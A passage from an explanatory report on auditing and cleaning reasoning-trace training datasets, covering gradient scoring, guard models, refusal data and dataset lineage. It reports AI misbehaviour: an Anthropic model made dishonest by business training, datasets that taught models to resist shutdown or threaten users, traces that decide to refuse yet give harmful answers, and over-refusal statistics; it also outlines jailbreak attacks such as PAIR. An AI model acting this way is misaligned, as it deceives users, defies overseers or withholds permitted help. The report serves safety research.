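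Their method uses gradients. A row's gradient is a list of numbers that describes how training on that row would adjust the model's parameters. The team computed a compressed gradient for each training row and for a set of unsafe responses, then measured how closely they matched. In one experiment, if *g*(*x*) is the gradient of row *x* and *u*₁ to *u*ₘ are the unsafe responses, the row's score was

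*s*(*x*) = (1/*m*) Σ *g*(*x*) · *g*(*u*ⱼ).

The dot means multiplying corresponding numbers and adding the results. Suppose a model has two parameters and an unsafe response has the gradient (1, −2). A row with the gradient (2, −1) scores 2 + 2 = 4, because it would push both parameters in the same direction as the unsafe response. A row with the gradient (−1, 1) scores −1 − 2 = −3.

To test the method, Reddy and colleagues used models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure computer code. They scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code against the models' harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For a Mistral model, a random insecure example outscored a random secure one 86.5% of the time. For a Qwen model the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The method can therefore detect a connection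 that is not visible in the text, but how well depends on the model. A score computed with one model also did not always work for another model's responses.

Reddy and colleagues then scored all 939,343 rows of Tulu 3, which took about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. The rows ranked most similar to unsafe responses included failed attempts to use software tools, arithmetic word problems, and plain coding tasks, none of which a content auditor would have reason to flag.

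Reddy and colleagues also cite He and colleagues (2024), who found that a small, harmless-looking part of a dataset can cause most of the damage to a model's safety. After a model trained on 100 such examples, attempts to get harmful answers from it succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after training on 100 random ones. Mathematics questions were over-represented among the damaging examples, which is a concern for trace datasets because they contain so much mathematics.

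The scores rank rows but do not set a threshold above which a row counts as harmful, so this kind of audit can show an auditor which rows to inspect first but not how many are harmful.

### Predicting side effects by reading the data

Even a leading developer can fail to foresee the effects of its training. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with adversarial agents, then found that this training had contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour. Anthropic left the training out of Opus 4.8, which did not misbehave in the same way when running a simulated vending-machine business, but fell for more scams and made less money.

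In November 2026, researchers at the AI research lab Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, reported a test of whether people can predict such effects. Their paper, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), cites the Opus 4.7 case as an example of business-skills data that looked ordinary and increased dishonesty. Anthropic refers to "training" rather than to a dataset, so it is unclear how much someone reading only the data could have noticed.

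The team showed machine-learning researchers datasets of about 150 prompts and responses, and asked which of eight behaviours a model would pick up from each. The options included resisting shutdown, threatening the user and writing as if it were the nineteenth century. One dataset consisted of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised.

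After excluding four people who failed an attention check, the team had 168 predictions from 21 researchers about 64 datasets. In 63% of trials, the researchers named a behaviour that the data did cause. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets caused several of the eight behaviours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86% of trials.

A stricter count accepts only the one behaviour that each dataset was meant to cause. The researchers scored 21% on this count and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57%, while guessing would score 12.5%. The model scored higher on the looser count largely because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused, so the stricter count is a better measure of its skill.

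The task was in some ways easier than a real audit. The researchers had a list of eight possible answers and could read the whole dataset. They saw only ten rows unless they asked for more, and typically spent 2.6 minutes on each dataset. An auditor of a trace dataset may have a million long rows to check and no list of behaviours to look for. When Claude Opus 4.8 had to suggest four possible side effects without such a list, none matched the intended side effect in 19% of the full collection of 6,575 datasets.

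There is some reason to think prediction could improve. Ye and colleagues trained five other models on each dataset, and 72% of the datasets caused the intended behaviour in all five. The rate was lower, at 53%, for the most surprising datasets. The side effects therefore depend largely on the data, not just the model, so an auditor could in principle detect them before training.

The datasets were synthetic, much smaller than those developers normally use, and made up of short exchanges rather than long reasoning traces. Some side effects were weak or did not reappear when the team retrained the model.

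## Filtering and repairing trace data

After an audit identifies rows that look dangerous, the dataset builder still has to decide how to handle them. Builders of new datasets can choose the questions and the teacher model with safety in mind. Once the traces exist, builders can screen whole traces or single sentences, rewrite the unsafe ones, or add examples of safe behaviour. The studies below tested these steps mainly on harmful requests rather than on ordinary trace data.

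### Choosing the questions and the teacher

Leaving out questions on dangerous subjects takes the least effort of any step, because the teacher never writes harmful answers to them. But it cannot prevent harmful responses to innocent questions, such as the video-game question described earlier. It also does not stop harmless reasoning from weakening a student's refusals.

Some dataset builders choose prompts by how a model responds to them. SafeChain, a safety dataset from Jiang and colleagues, includes a prompt only if all five of the teacher model's responses were safe. If the teacher responds safely with probability α, the prompt is kept with probability α⁵. A prompt that gets a safe response 95% of the time has a 77% chance of being kept, while one that gets a safe response half the time has a 3% chance. The dataset therefore consists mostly of prompts that the teacher already handles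 well.

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on models' own responses. Its safety score averages the rate of harmful responses on three benchmarks with the over-refusal rate, so lower is better. Qwen3-8B scored 19.6% before training on responses selected this way and 21.3% after, so the rule did not make it safer.

The choice of teacher can affect reasoning as well as safety. In the same study, Qwen3-1.7B and a distilled R1 model of similar size each trained on safety data written by the other. The R1 model's safety score improved by 14.3 points, but Qwen3-1.7B's average reasoning score fell by 22.6 points. The imprinting experiments showed that a teacher that refuses reliably may also pass on tendencies that a refusal test does not detect.

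### Screening traces and sentences

Most guard models are trained to judge prompts and answers. *ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot test in which Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 73.5% on answers and 61.8% on the traces that preceded them. The team therefore trained a guard model specifically for traces, also called ReasoningShield.

Its training questions came from two safety benchmarks and from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Four open-weight models, including QwQ-32B and OpenThinker-7B, wrote the traces. Three other language models then labelled each trace as safe, potentially harmful or harmful. "Potentially harmful" meant that the trace might help with a risky request but lacked actionable details. Majority vote settled most disagreements, and human experts labelled the traces on which all three models disagreed.

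The team trained small Llama models in two stages. In the first, the Llama models learned to imitate a written analysis and label for each of about 4,000 traces on which the three labelling models had agreed. In the second, the Llama models learned to prefer a correct analysis over an incorrect one for each of about 3,000 disputed traces.

On 1,200 human-labelled traces, the three-billion-parameter version of ReasoningShield had an F1 score of 92.2%, compared with 74.0% for Llama Guard 3. ReasoningShield's instructions may explain much of this lead. Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model, scored 81.9% with Llama Guard's instructions and 90.6% with ReasoningShield's.

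ReasoningShield found 93.4% of the unsafe traces. Its accuracy and precision imply that it also flagged about 14% of the safe ones, close to the rate that Wu and colleagues measured for their best guard model. When it had to separate all three levels of harm, its accuracy fell from 90.5% to 81.2%. This weakness is significant because the line between "potentially harmful" and "harmful" is closest to the definition of hazardous operational content.

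Screening a trace sentence by sentence would let a dataset builder remove the harmful sentences and keep the rest. But Kakkar and colleagues found that detectors label single sentences poorly, and several sentences can be harmful together even if each looks harmless. Cutting sentences also leaves gaps in the reasoning. A student model trained on the cut traces would learn to skip those steps, and the remaining text might still reveal the missing content.

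### Five risky patterns in refusals

Training on a response that passes a safety filter can still teach a model undesirable behavior. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2026) reports this from an attempt to make reasoning models safer by training them on refusals from DeepSeek-R1.

The team combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates and had R1 respond to the resulting 4,000 requests. It used ReasoningShield to select safe responses, then trained four models on 1,000 of them and on responses to 100 harmless questions. One test used PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewording a harmful request based on the target's replies. Training reduced the attack's success rate against a seven-billion-parameter distilled R1 model only from 66% to 54%.

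The team then identified five risky patterns in R1's traces. In the invented examples below, a user asks the model to play a burglar and explain how to break into a house.

| Pattern | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of safety awareness | The trace never recognises that the request is harmful | The model treats the break-in as a technical puzzle |
| Strong vacillation | The trace recognises the harm but considers fulfilling the harmful request itself | The model considers whether the role-play makes it acceptable to give a method |
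| Weak vacillation | The trace rejects the harmful request but considers going along with its harmless framing | The model decides to refuse, but in the burglar's voice |
| Harmful additions | The trace includes details that help with the harmful goal, even as a warning | The model names a weakness in a common lock while explaining why it must refuse |
| Inconsistency | The answer contradicts the conclusion of the trace | The trace concludes that the model should refuse, but the answer gives a method |

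OpenAI's o3 model labelled the responses before and after filtering with ReasoningShield. Most of the patterns became much rarer, but the share of responses with weak vacillation rose from 0.33 to 0.66.

The share of responses showing weak vacillation rose because the filter removed many other responses but kept these, since a refusal in a burglar's voice contains nothing directly harmful. For example, if 33 of 100 responses show weak vacillation and the filter keeps 50 responses, including all 33, the share rises from 0.33 to 0.66. The filter can at most keep every such response, so a doubling of the share implies that it rejected at least half of R1's responses.

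The team trained the seven-billion-parameter model on sets of 250 filtered responses. Removing every pattern except weak vacillation did not reduce the success rate of attacks, but removing weak vacillation as well cut it from 45% to 21%. A student model that learns to go along with a harmful request's framing apparently becomes more likely to supply the harmful content too.

Discarding every response with any of the five patterns would have left 6.6% of the data, or about 264 of 4,000 responses. At that rate, a dataset builder who wanted 1,000 clean responses would have to generate about 15,000.

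So little would remain because the patterns are common and a response fails if it shows even one. The jailbreak templates probably made weak vacillation more likely, since they often include instructions to adopt a persona or an unusual format. The labelling was also strict: a refusal counted as weak vacillation even if it only kept the user's requested output format. A dataset of mathematics problems would presumably lose far less.

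### Preventing the patterns during generation

Zhang and colleagues then changed the instructions they gave R1 for writing its responses. In one version, they told it to look out for illegal or unethical requests. In a stricter version, they told it to refuse such requests immediately, without considering other ways to fulfil them, and to begin the answer with "Sorry". They also tried short traces from GPT-4o, traces in which GPT-4o checked a list of harms, and fixed refusals with no trace.

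The table gives averages over the four student models. Attack success covers plain harmful requests, persuasive rewordings and PAIR.

| Safety data | Attack success | Reasoning score | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting models) | 58.8% | 64.8% | 2.0% |
| R1, no special instructions | 40.8% | 64.0% | 1.9% |
| R1, told to look for risks | 11.5% | 65.1% | 5.5% |
| R1, told to refuse immediately | 5.7% | 62.7% | 7.5% |
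| GPT-4o, short traces | 6.8% | 63.7% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o, checklist of harms | 4.2% | 64.1% | 9.4% |
| Refusals with no trace | 31.5% | 56.0% | 4.8% |

Prevention worked far better than filtering R1's ordinary responses. However, the team also ran the new responses through ReasoningShield, so the experiment compares filtering alone with prevention followed by filtering. The strictest instructions made some student models perform worse. The reasoning score of a distilled Llama model fell from 47.2% to 41.9%.

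The over-refusal figures are probably too favourable, because the 100 harmless training questions and the 150 questions the team used to measure over-refusal all came from XSTest. Without the harmless questions in training, over-refusal was as high as 54.7%.

Deleting the trace and keeping only the refusal is a poor repair. It left the student models much easier to attack than the other methods did, and it damaged their reasoning. Lee and colleagues found the same in most of their models when they removed the traces from refusals.

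Filtering refusals to make a student model safer may not protect its other abilities. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes student models that became less safe after training on another model's refusals. Removing what the paper calls "boundary" refusals substantially improved safety, but the students remained worse at mathematics.

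### Rewriting unsafe responses

Rewriting an unsafe response lets a dataset builder keep the question. In *GUARD* (2026), a method for making reasoning models forget unwanted material, Llama Guard 3 picks out unsafe traces and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini rewrites them as refusals. Its instructions are to remove operational details and harmful reasoning, and to prevent any unsafe inference before the refusal. GPT-5.4-mini also audits the rewritten text, so it may overlook its own mistakes.

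A rewriter usually knows the answer a trace has to reach, which can make the rewritten trace worse to learn from. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared traces that a model wrote with and without seeing the answer, using only traces that reached the correct answer and controlling for length. Student models learned much less from the traces written with the answer in view. The harm came from telling the model to justify the answer, not from showing it the answer.

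The effect disappeared on tasks that required no derivation, so rewriting a harmful response as a refusal, which requires little derivation, may do little damage. The risk is greater if a builder removes a dangerous step from a chemistry trace and asks a model to reconnect the remaining steps to the same conclusion. Rewriting can also leave a teacher's tendencies in place, as Tang and Yen found.

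### ThinkSafe: safety data from the student itself

Lee and colleagues have the student write its own safety data instead of using an outside teacher. Their method, ThinkSafe, adds to each harmful prompt a note that the prompt is harmful and an instruction to refuse. Harmless prompts get no added instruction. Llama Guard 3 filters out responses it classifies as unsafe, and the student trains on the rest. The training data omits the added instruction, so the student learns to refuse without it.

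The rationale is that a student should change less if it trains on text it was already likely to write. Let *p* be the student's original probabilities for every possible response to a prompt, and α the probability that a response passes the filter. Let *p*⁺ be the same probabilities restricted to responses that pass, and rescaled to add up to 1. For any training data *r* made up of passing responses,

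*D*(*r* ‖ *p*) = −log α + *D*(*r* ‖ *p*⁺),

where *D* is the measure of drift that Kini and colleagues used. The first term is the same for all such data. If 99% of responses pass, it is about 0.01. The second term is zero if the data consists of the student's own filtered responses, and positive if a teacher with different habits wrote it.

This minimum applies only to the harmless prompts, because the added instruction changes how the student responds to harmful ones. The equation describes the training data rather than the trained model, so it does not guarantee that the model will retain its reasoning.

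Lee and colleagues tested the method on seven models, using prompts from SafeChain. The reasoning score averages four benchmarks in mathematics and science.

| Model | Discarded, harmless prompts | Discarded, harmful prompts | Harmful responses on HarmBench, before and after | Reasoning score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.07% | 4.84% | 68.4% → 40.4% | 45.0% → 44.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.93% | 3.29% | 52.7% → 28.7% | 64.9% → 64.4% |
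| Qwen3-4B | 0.63% | 0.35% | 38.2% → 9.6% | 74.5% → 77.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74% | 0.16% | 35.1% → 9.1% | 76.1% → 78.4% |
| Distilled R1, 1.5B | 11.01% | 12.86% | 67.3% → 53.0% | 53.8% → 57.3% |
| Distilled R1, 7B | 2.69% | 2.93% | 57.0% → 40.2% | 69.2% → 69.6% |
| Distilled R1, 8B | 0.81% | 0.48% | 52.3% → 27.1% | 67.7% → 67.6% |

Every model became safer, and none lost more than one point in reasoning. Over-refusal rose by at most two points. The smallest distilled R1 model had by far the most responses discarded and still gave harmful responses to half of the HarmBench requests. The method therefore seems to depend on how well the student can already refuse.

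The safety results rely heavily on Llama Guard 3, which both filtered the training data and judged the harmful responses. It performed weakly in the ReasoningShield pilot, so it may have let some unsafe traces through. Filtering with another guard model gave very similar results, but Llama Guard 3 still judged the responses. The experiments also covered only single exchanges and adapter training.

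ThinkSafe may not work on a model that has had no safety training. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) uses self-generated data at an earlier stage. A base model writes documents and reasoning traces about safety and general tasks. Another model screens each trace and answer, and the base model then continues training on those that pass.

### Adding safety examples: STAR-1 and UnsafeChain

Adding safety examples to a dataset can restore refusals, but it doesn't remove any hazardous rows already there. STAR-1 and UnsafeChain, two collections of safety examples, take opposite approaches to difficult prompts.

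Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) filtered their data very strictly in *STAR-1*. They gathered 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. They gave DeepSeek-R1 each request with the relevant safety policy and collected its responses. GPT-4o then scored the responses for safety, use of the policy and sound reasoning, and only 2,368 received full marks on all three. From these, the team chose 1,000 that kept a balance of subjects and sources.

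Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2025) argue in *UnsafeChain* that this kind of selection leaves out the prompts a weak model most needs to learn from. They looked for prompts that drew an unsafe response from a distilled R1 model, had GPT-4.1 rewrite the responses, and used Llama Guard to check the results. Their 13,604 training examples are mostly jailbreaks but also include mathematics, code and factual questions.

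Tomar and colleagues trained the same models on both datasets under identical conditions. In the table, the first three scores are percentages of safe responses, and MATH-500 is a mathematics test.

| Model | Added data | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, 7B | None | 60.8% | 32.0% | 52.0% | 50.5% |
| Distilled R1, 7B | STAR-1 | 65.2% | 31.0% | 54.7% | 52.5% |
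| Distilled R1, 7B | UnsafeChain | 74.8% | 58.0% | 52.3% | 56.0% |
| Distilled R1, 8B | None | 64.8% | 31.6% | 53.0% | 46.5% |
| Distilled R1, 8B | STAR-1 | 67.6% | 48.0% | 57.7% | 44.5% |
| Distilled R1, 8B | UnsafeChain | 77.2% | 49.0% | 59.7% | 44.5% |

UnsafeChain's largest gains were on WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT, which also supplied some of its training prompts. Models trained on UnsafeChain performed similarly to those trained on STAR-1 on JailbreakBench, which supplied none of UnsafeChain's prompts. UnsafeChain is also nearly 14 times as large as STAR-1. The 7B model trained on a subset of 1,000 difficult UnsafeChain examples scored slightly below the one trained on STAR-1 on all three safety tests.

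STAR-1 did much better in its creators' own tests. Across five distilled R1 models, it raised the average share of safe responses by 40 points and lowered reasoning scores by 1.1 points. The way a developer trains on the data may explain much of the difference. Three teams measured the share of safe responses to StrongREJECT from the 7B model:

| Study | How the team trained on STAR-1 | Before | After |
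|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | All parameters, five passes through the data | 36.1% | 99.0% |
| Lee and colleagues | Adapter, five passes | 36.4% | 52.1% |
| Tomar and colleagues | Adapter, two passes | 32.0% | 31.0% |

The teams' test settings also differed, but the starting scores are close, so the training method is a likely cause of the gap. A builder who adds 1,000 safety examples to a public dataset cannot assume that every user will get the same benefit. The examples may also have less effect among a million other rows.

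STAR-1's main drawback is excess refusals. Zhang and colleagues found that the published 7B STAR-1 model refused 34.0% of safe XSTest questions, while a model trained on their strictest R1 data refused 6.7%. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by adding 915 harmless questions that resembled the harmful ones. Averaged over two models, over-refusal fell from 31.1% to 21.9%, but the share of safe responses on other tests also fell, from 94.0% to 90.3%. It is unclear whether UnsafeChain has the same drawback, because none of the 11 benchmarks in its study specifically measures excess refusals.

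### The cost of discarding legitimate material

Removing safe rows also removes material the student model could have learned from, a loss that is easy to overlook because refusal tests do not measure it. The risk is greatest in chemistry, biology and security, where legitimate work shares much of its vocabulary and detail with harmful text. For example, a filter that removed every trace about software flaws would also remove the ones that show administrators how to fix them.

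Some of this loss is unavoidable if the builder wants to limit a dual-use skill, because harmless rows can also teach it. A builder who only wants to remove hazardous operational content can be much more selective. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models kept their general abilities, but general tests can miss a loss in one specialised field.

ThinkSafe discarded between 0.6% and 11% of responses to harmless prompts, depending on the model that wrote them, which gives a rough idea of how often a guard model rejects such responses. Some of the discarded responses may have been unsafe. The prompts came from a safety dataset rather than from textbooks or code repositories, so the rates for technical material could be higher or lower.

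Filters developed on harmful questions may work poorly on technical datasets. ReasoningShield's training questions came from safety benchmarks and everyday instructions, so its training data probably included few long, harmless derivations in chemistry or security. The filter could therefore flag harmless text for being technical. It also first assigns the question to a risk category, so it might miss a dangerous step in the response to an innocent-looking exercise.

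Zhang and colleagues' instructions to o3 would be even less suitable, because they state that every query is harmful. As a result, o3 could classify an ordinary explanation of a chemical reaction as a harmful addition.

A builder can test a filter on a sample of the actual dataset, with specialists labelling the chemistry, biology and security rows. Counting discarded rows separately for each subject is also important, because a low overall figure can hide a large loss in one subject. If a filter removed 1% of the mathematics and code in a dataset like OpenThoughts3 and 10% of the science, it would discard only 21,000 of the 1.2 million rows, or 1.75%.

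## Tracing where a trace came from

Removing a hazardous row from one dataset does not remove its copies from others. To find those copies, and to judge what else the same teacher model may have written, people need records of where the data came from. A dataset's provenance is the record of its origin, including which model wrote it and under what terms. Its lineage is the chain of earlier datasets its builders drew on.

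A dataset can have a documented lineage and an unknown provenance, as Project Solace does.

### What a useful record would hold

A useful record would have at least six entries. The table fills them in for OpenThoughts3.

| Entry | OpenThoughts3 | What the entry is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher and exact version | QwQ-32B | Finding other datasets by the same teacher |
| Origin of the questions | Forum posts, contest problems, textbook extracts, model-written problems | Choosing which subjects to audit first |
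| Date of generation | 2025 | Checking that the named teacher existed at the time |
| Terms | Permissive licence on the teacher | Deciding whether others may share the data |
| Filters | Removal of exact duplicates in mathematics and science; no safety screening | Knowing which checks remain to be done |
| Parent datasets and their versions | One or two question sources per subject | Finding copies of a bad row |

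If a dataset mixes several sources, each row needs its own entries. The record should also list the model that wrote the trace separately from the model that wrote the answer, because they may be different.

On the Hub, this information belongs in the dataset card, the page that describes a dataset. A card combines free text with fields that software can read, such as the licence, language, size and source datasets. Croissant, a format the industry consortium MLCommons introduced in 2024, describes a dataset's creators, licence, publication date, files and columns. It can also hold each file's checksum, a short code calculated from the contents, so two people can confirm they have the same version. A publisher can complete a card or a basic Croissant file without naming the teacher or the filters.

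Other formats record similar information. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, mention datasheets, which document a dataset's contents, collection and intended uses. They also mention SPDX and CycloneDX, which list software components and now extend to AI models. They point out that these formats specify what to record but depend on the licence information being available and reliable.

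### How often the record exists

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues collected the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on the Hub on 8 August 2025. The metadata listed a training dataset for only 136,890 models (7.1%), and a base model for 29.6%. Among the more popular models and their ancestors, the team found 12,514 different dataset names and could match 10,193 to a dataset on the Hub, which left nearly one in five unmatched.

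The 7.1% figure covers all kinds of models, including abandoned experiments, so the share could be higher or lower among models trained on reasoning traces. Developers who name one dataset may also have trained their model on others.

Licence information is a useful test of how well records survive copying, because most open licences require people to pass it on. Of 1,015 datasets labelled as permissively licensed, only 3.5% included the full licence text. Few datasets had both the text and a copyright notice, and only 16 of the 58 links from those datasets to models preserved the notice, which is often the only record of whom to contact about the data.

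In July 2026, the same research group (Jewitt, Li and colleagues) traced licences further in *Don't Trust the Label*, following 232,270 chains that each run from a dataset to a model to an application that uses the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. In the rest, permissive licences survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while every category of licence with stronger conditions survived less than 7%.

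Some of those conditions concern safety. Licences written for machine learning can prohibit uses such as surveillance, but they were kept in only 4.2% of steps from model to application. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence of this type, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence chose a different type. An earlier audit by the group, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that 35.5% of steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

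These figures describe labels, and a changed label is not always a breach, because a developer can license an application's own code permissively and still obey the conditions on the model inside it. The chains also overlap heavily, so a few popular datasets strongly affect the percentages. In *Don't Trust the Label*, the top 10% of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the steps at which a model gained a licence label that its dataset lacked. Correcting a few records could therefore repair many chains.

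People would have to pass on a warning about hazardous rows through the same cards and files, and no licence would require them to copy it, so it would probably disappear at least as often.

### Rebuilding the family tree

When publishers do not record lineage in a standard form, researchers can try to reconstruct it from papers, blog posts and dataset cards. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) automated this work in *Tracing the Roots*, starting with 83 popular text datasets, including OpenThoughts3 and the earlier OpenThoughts set of 114,000 examples.

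For each dataset, one language model reads the card and looks for links to papers, blogs and code. Other models collect that material and extract the names of the source datasets. For every source, they record how the builder used it, a confidence level and the passage that supports the claim. A further model merges duplicate records, matches informal names to datasets on the Hub, and discards any claimed source that is newer than the dataset. The system then repeats the process for each source, stopping at datasets that have no known sources or date from before 2020.

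The 83 starting points led to a graph of 430 datasets and 971 links. Mathematics datasets had an average depth of 2.92 generations, compared with 1.05 for general conversation and writing. Only 44 datasets covered science, and just 16% of their sources were science datasets. An auditor worried about chemistry or biology might therefore cover much of the documented supply by checking fairly few original collections.

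#### How far to trust the links

Li and colleagues do not report how many of the 971 links are correct or how many real links the system missed. People reviewed the links in which the models had low confidence, so mistakes made with high confidence could remain. At least one published date is wrong. The results list FineWeb, a collection of web text that Hugging Face released in 2024, as dating from September 2021. Because the system uses dates to reject impossible links, such errors can make it keep false links or discard true ones.

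Another lineage graph from the same laboratory roughly shows how much the results depend on the method. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a platform that compares training datasets, started from 70 datasets and built a graph of 411 datasets and 941 links. It put the average depth of mathematics datasets at 5.18 and the maximum at 11, whereas the maximum in *Tracing the Roots* is 9. The two projects chose different starting points and may have calculated depth differently, so both sets of figures are best treated as approximate. *OpenDataArena* also attributes 435 source nodes to a single reasoning dataset, more than the 411 datasets in its whole graph, so the 435 presumably include repeats.

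Neither system can find a source that a publisher forgot or chose to hide. This is a serious gap for hazardous content, because someone who collected data in breach of a provider's terms has a reason not to document it.

### What benchmark questions reveal

Li and colleagues used their graph to trace benchmark questions. These questions should not be in training data, because a model that has seen them can score well without having the ability the benchmark tests. They are good markers for how rows spread because they are harmless and easy to recognise.

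The team counted exact text matches between the benchmark questions and the downstream datasets, and found contamination in 19 datasets. One path begins with TheoremQA, a test of mathematics and science, and passes through the OpenThoughts set of one million examples.

| Dataset | Drew on | TheoremQA questions found, out of 799 |
|---|---|---|
| MathInstruct | TheoremQA | 535 (67.0%) |
| OpenThoughts2-1M | MathInstruct | 71 (8.9%) |
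| OmniThought-0528 | OpenThoughts2-1M, through an earlier OmniThought set | 35 (4.4%) |

The percentages are shares of the benchmark, not of the training dataset. In another case, Caco, a dataset of 1.3 million rows, contained 1,672 questions from the mathematics test Omni-MATH. That is 38% of the test but, if each question appears once, only about 0.13% of Caco, so someone browsing a few hundred rows could easily have seen none of the questions. Caco's builders had used two other datasets that contained the test, rather than including it directly.

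A row can also reach a dataset by more than one path. The dataset open-instruct-v1 included an older collection twice, once directly and once as part of Alpaca, a well-known set of instructions. As a result, 46.5% of its rows were exact duplicates. Removing only one of those sources would leave the other copy in place.

Exact matching misses reworded questions, so contamination is probably higher than measured. A match also does not prove how the question got into the dataset, because a builder could have copied it directly from the benchmark.

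#### Why hazardous rows may spread differently

The results show that small numbers of unwanted rows can pass through several generations of datasets unnoticed. Li and colleagues searched for benchmark questions and duplicates rather than hazardous text, so the results do not show that hazardous rows have spread this way.

How a dataset reuses an earlier one also matters. Some builders copy whole rows, including the trace, while others keep the question and have a stronger teacher model write a new trace. Both methods preserve benchmark questions, but only copying preserves a hazardous trace. A new teacher might refuse a harmful question, or it might write a different hazardous response that nobody has checked.

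*Tracing the Roots* records the type of each link, which would help separate these cases. However, when the documentation is vague, the system may label the link as direct copying by default. Someone using the graph to follow hazardous traces could therefore overestimate how many links carried them.

Builders may also have treated the two kinds of row differently. A safety filter could remove a hazardous row at any generation and leave benchmark questions alone. To check this, a researcher would need to search a dataset's descendants for hazardous rows already identified in the parent.

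### Matching individual rows

Such a search has to compare the rows themselves. In *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for reinforcement learning datasets, whose questions have answers a computer can check. They traced more than 99.7% of 1,450,827 rows to 20 original sources, such as a competition or website.

Their method first puts all the questions in a common format and calculates a hash of each one, which is a fixed-length code that is always the same for identical texts. The software can then find exact copies quickly by comparing hashes, and the dates of the datasets indicate where each question appeared first.

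This comparison fails if a question's wording differs even slightly between datasets. "A train leaves at 14:50" and "A train departs at 14:50" have completely different hashes. For the unmatched questions, the team had a language model convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, searched for the closest matches, and had people judge them case by case. If too many questions remained unmatched, the team looked for missing sources and started again.

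The same approach found 36,148 rows that matched benchmark questions with at least 90% similarity, some of them lightly reworded. Huang and colleagues also found many leaked questions at around 80% similarity, which this count leaves out, especially where someone had turned a multiple-choice question into an open-ended one.

The main advantage of row matching over a graph built from papers and cards is that it doesn't rely on honest documentation. But it requires access to both datasets, and human checks become expensive for millions of rows. The study matched questions, not traces. Two datasets can contain the same question with traces from different teachers, so tracking a hazardous trace would require matching the trace as well.

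### Two cards that name Claude

Even a detailed model card can leave it unclear who or what wrote a trace. One public card describes a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B fine-tuned on about 21,500 examples of "Claude Opus" reasoning. The publisher discloses that in about 62% of them (roughly 13,300 rows), the final answer came from Opus but the trace was reconstructed afterwards as a plausible approximation of the missing reasoning.

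This unusually frank disclosure is useful because it shows that most of the reasoning the model learned from did not come from the teacher named in its title. Any hazardous detail or unwanted tendency in those traces could come from whatever produced the reconstruction, and tests of Claude would not reveal it. An auditor who found a hazardous passage might also blame Claude for text it did not write.

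The publisher inspected other datasets described as Claude distillations and rejected several. Some contained synthetic text that was merely labeled as being in a model's style. Others were copies that seemed to exist only to attract downloads.

On a second card, for a dataset of 115,264 examples, the publisher presents the removal of identifying text as an advantage. The publisher removed all system prompts (the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave), AI personas and role-play. The stated purpose is to stop a student model from calling itself Claude, which is a reasonable aim for a developer. The publisher also discloses the claimed teacher models, in a column that attributes 92.4% of the rows to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the rest to "Claude Opus 4.6/4.7".

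The removed text was still useful evidence, because a system prompt can indicate which product a response came from, what the model had permission to do and sometimes the date. Without it, the column is the main evidence of which model wrote each row, and anyone merging the dataset into a larger one can easily delete that column. The column also uses one label for both Opus versions, so it doesn't show which of them wrote a given row.

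### Identifying a teacher without a record

When the label is missing or doubtful, an investigator could try to identify the teacher model from its writing. The usual approach is to collect text from several known models, train a classifier to tell them apart, and apply it to the unknown text.

Trace datasets make attribution difficult in several ways. A classifier trained on five models will assign text from a sixth to one of the five unless it has an option to abstain. A student model trained on Claude's responses may write like Claude, so its text could be mistaken for Claude's. Reconstructed traces may be close imitations by design. An investigator can combine weak evidence from thousands of rows by the same author, but in a merged dataset a single hazardous row may be the only sample from its author.

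The presence or absence of a statement such as "I am Claude" is poor evidence of whether Claude wrote a trace. Publishers can remove the statement from text Claude wrote, and a student model trained on text that contains it may repeat it.

Providers could make a trace's source easier to identify by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that someone with the right key can detect. This only works for models whose providers have added one, and heavy rewording can weaken the pattern.

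A related task is to identify a model's parent, the model it was fine-tuned from. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tested this on five family trees, with the original ancestor of each tree given. On probes from the training set, the best method chose the right parent 83.7% of the time. On new probes, the best method was right 55.8% of the time, slightly better than a simpler comparison of the models' outputs, which was right 50.7% of the time.

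Comparing the parameters of all the models identified every parent-child link, but not which model in each pair came first. An investigator may therefore be able to find close relatives of an open-weight model even if their model cards are blank. These results concern fine-tuned models and do not give error rates for identifying which teacher model generated a piece of text.

### A worked recall

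Suppose an auditor finds one row of hazardous operational content in a public trace dataset, and the publisher deletes the row. The Hub keeps earlier versions of a dataset, so the publisher must also remove the row from the history. People who have already downloaded the file will still have the row.

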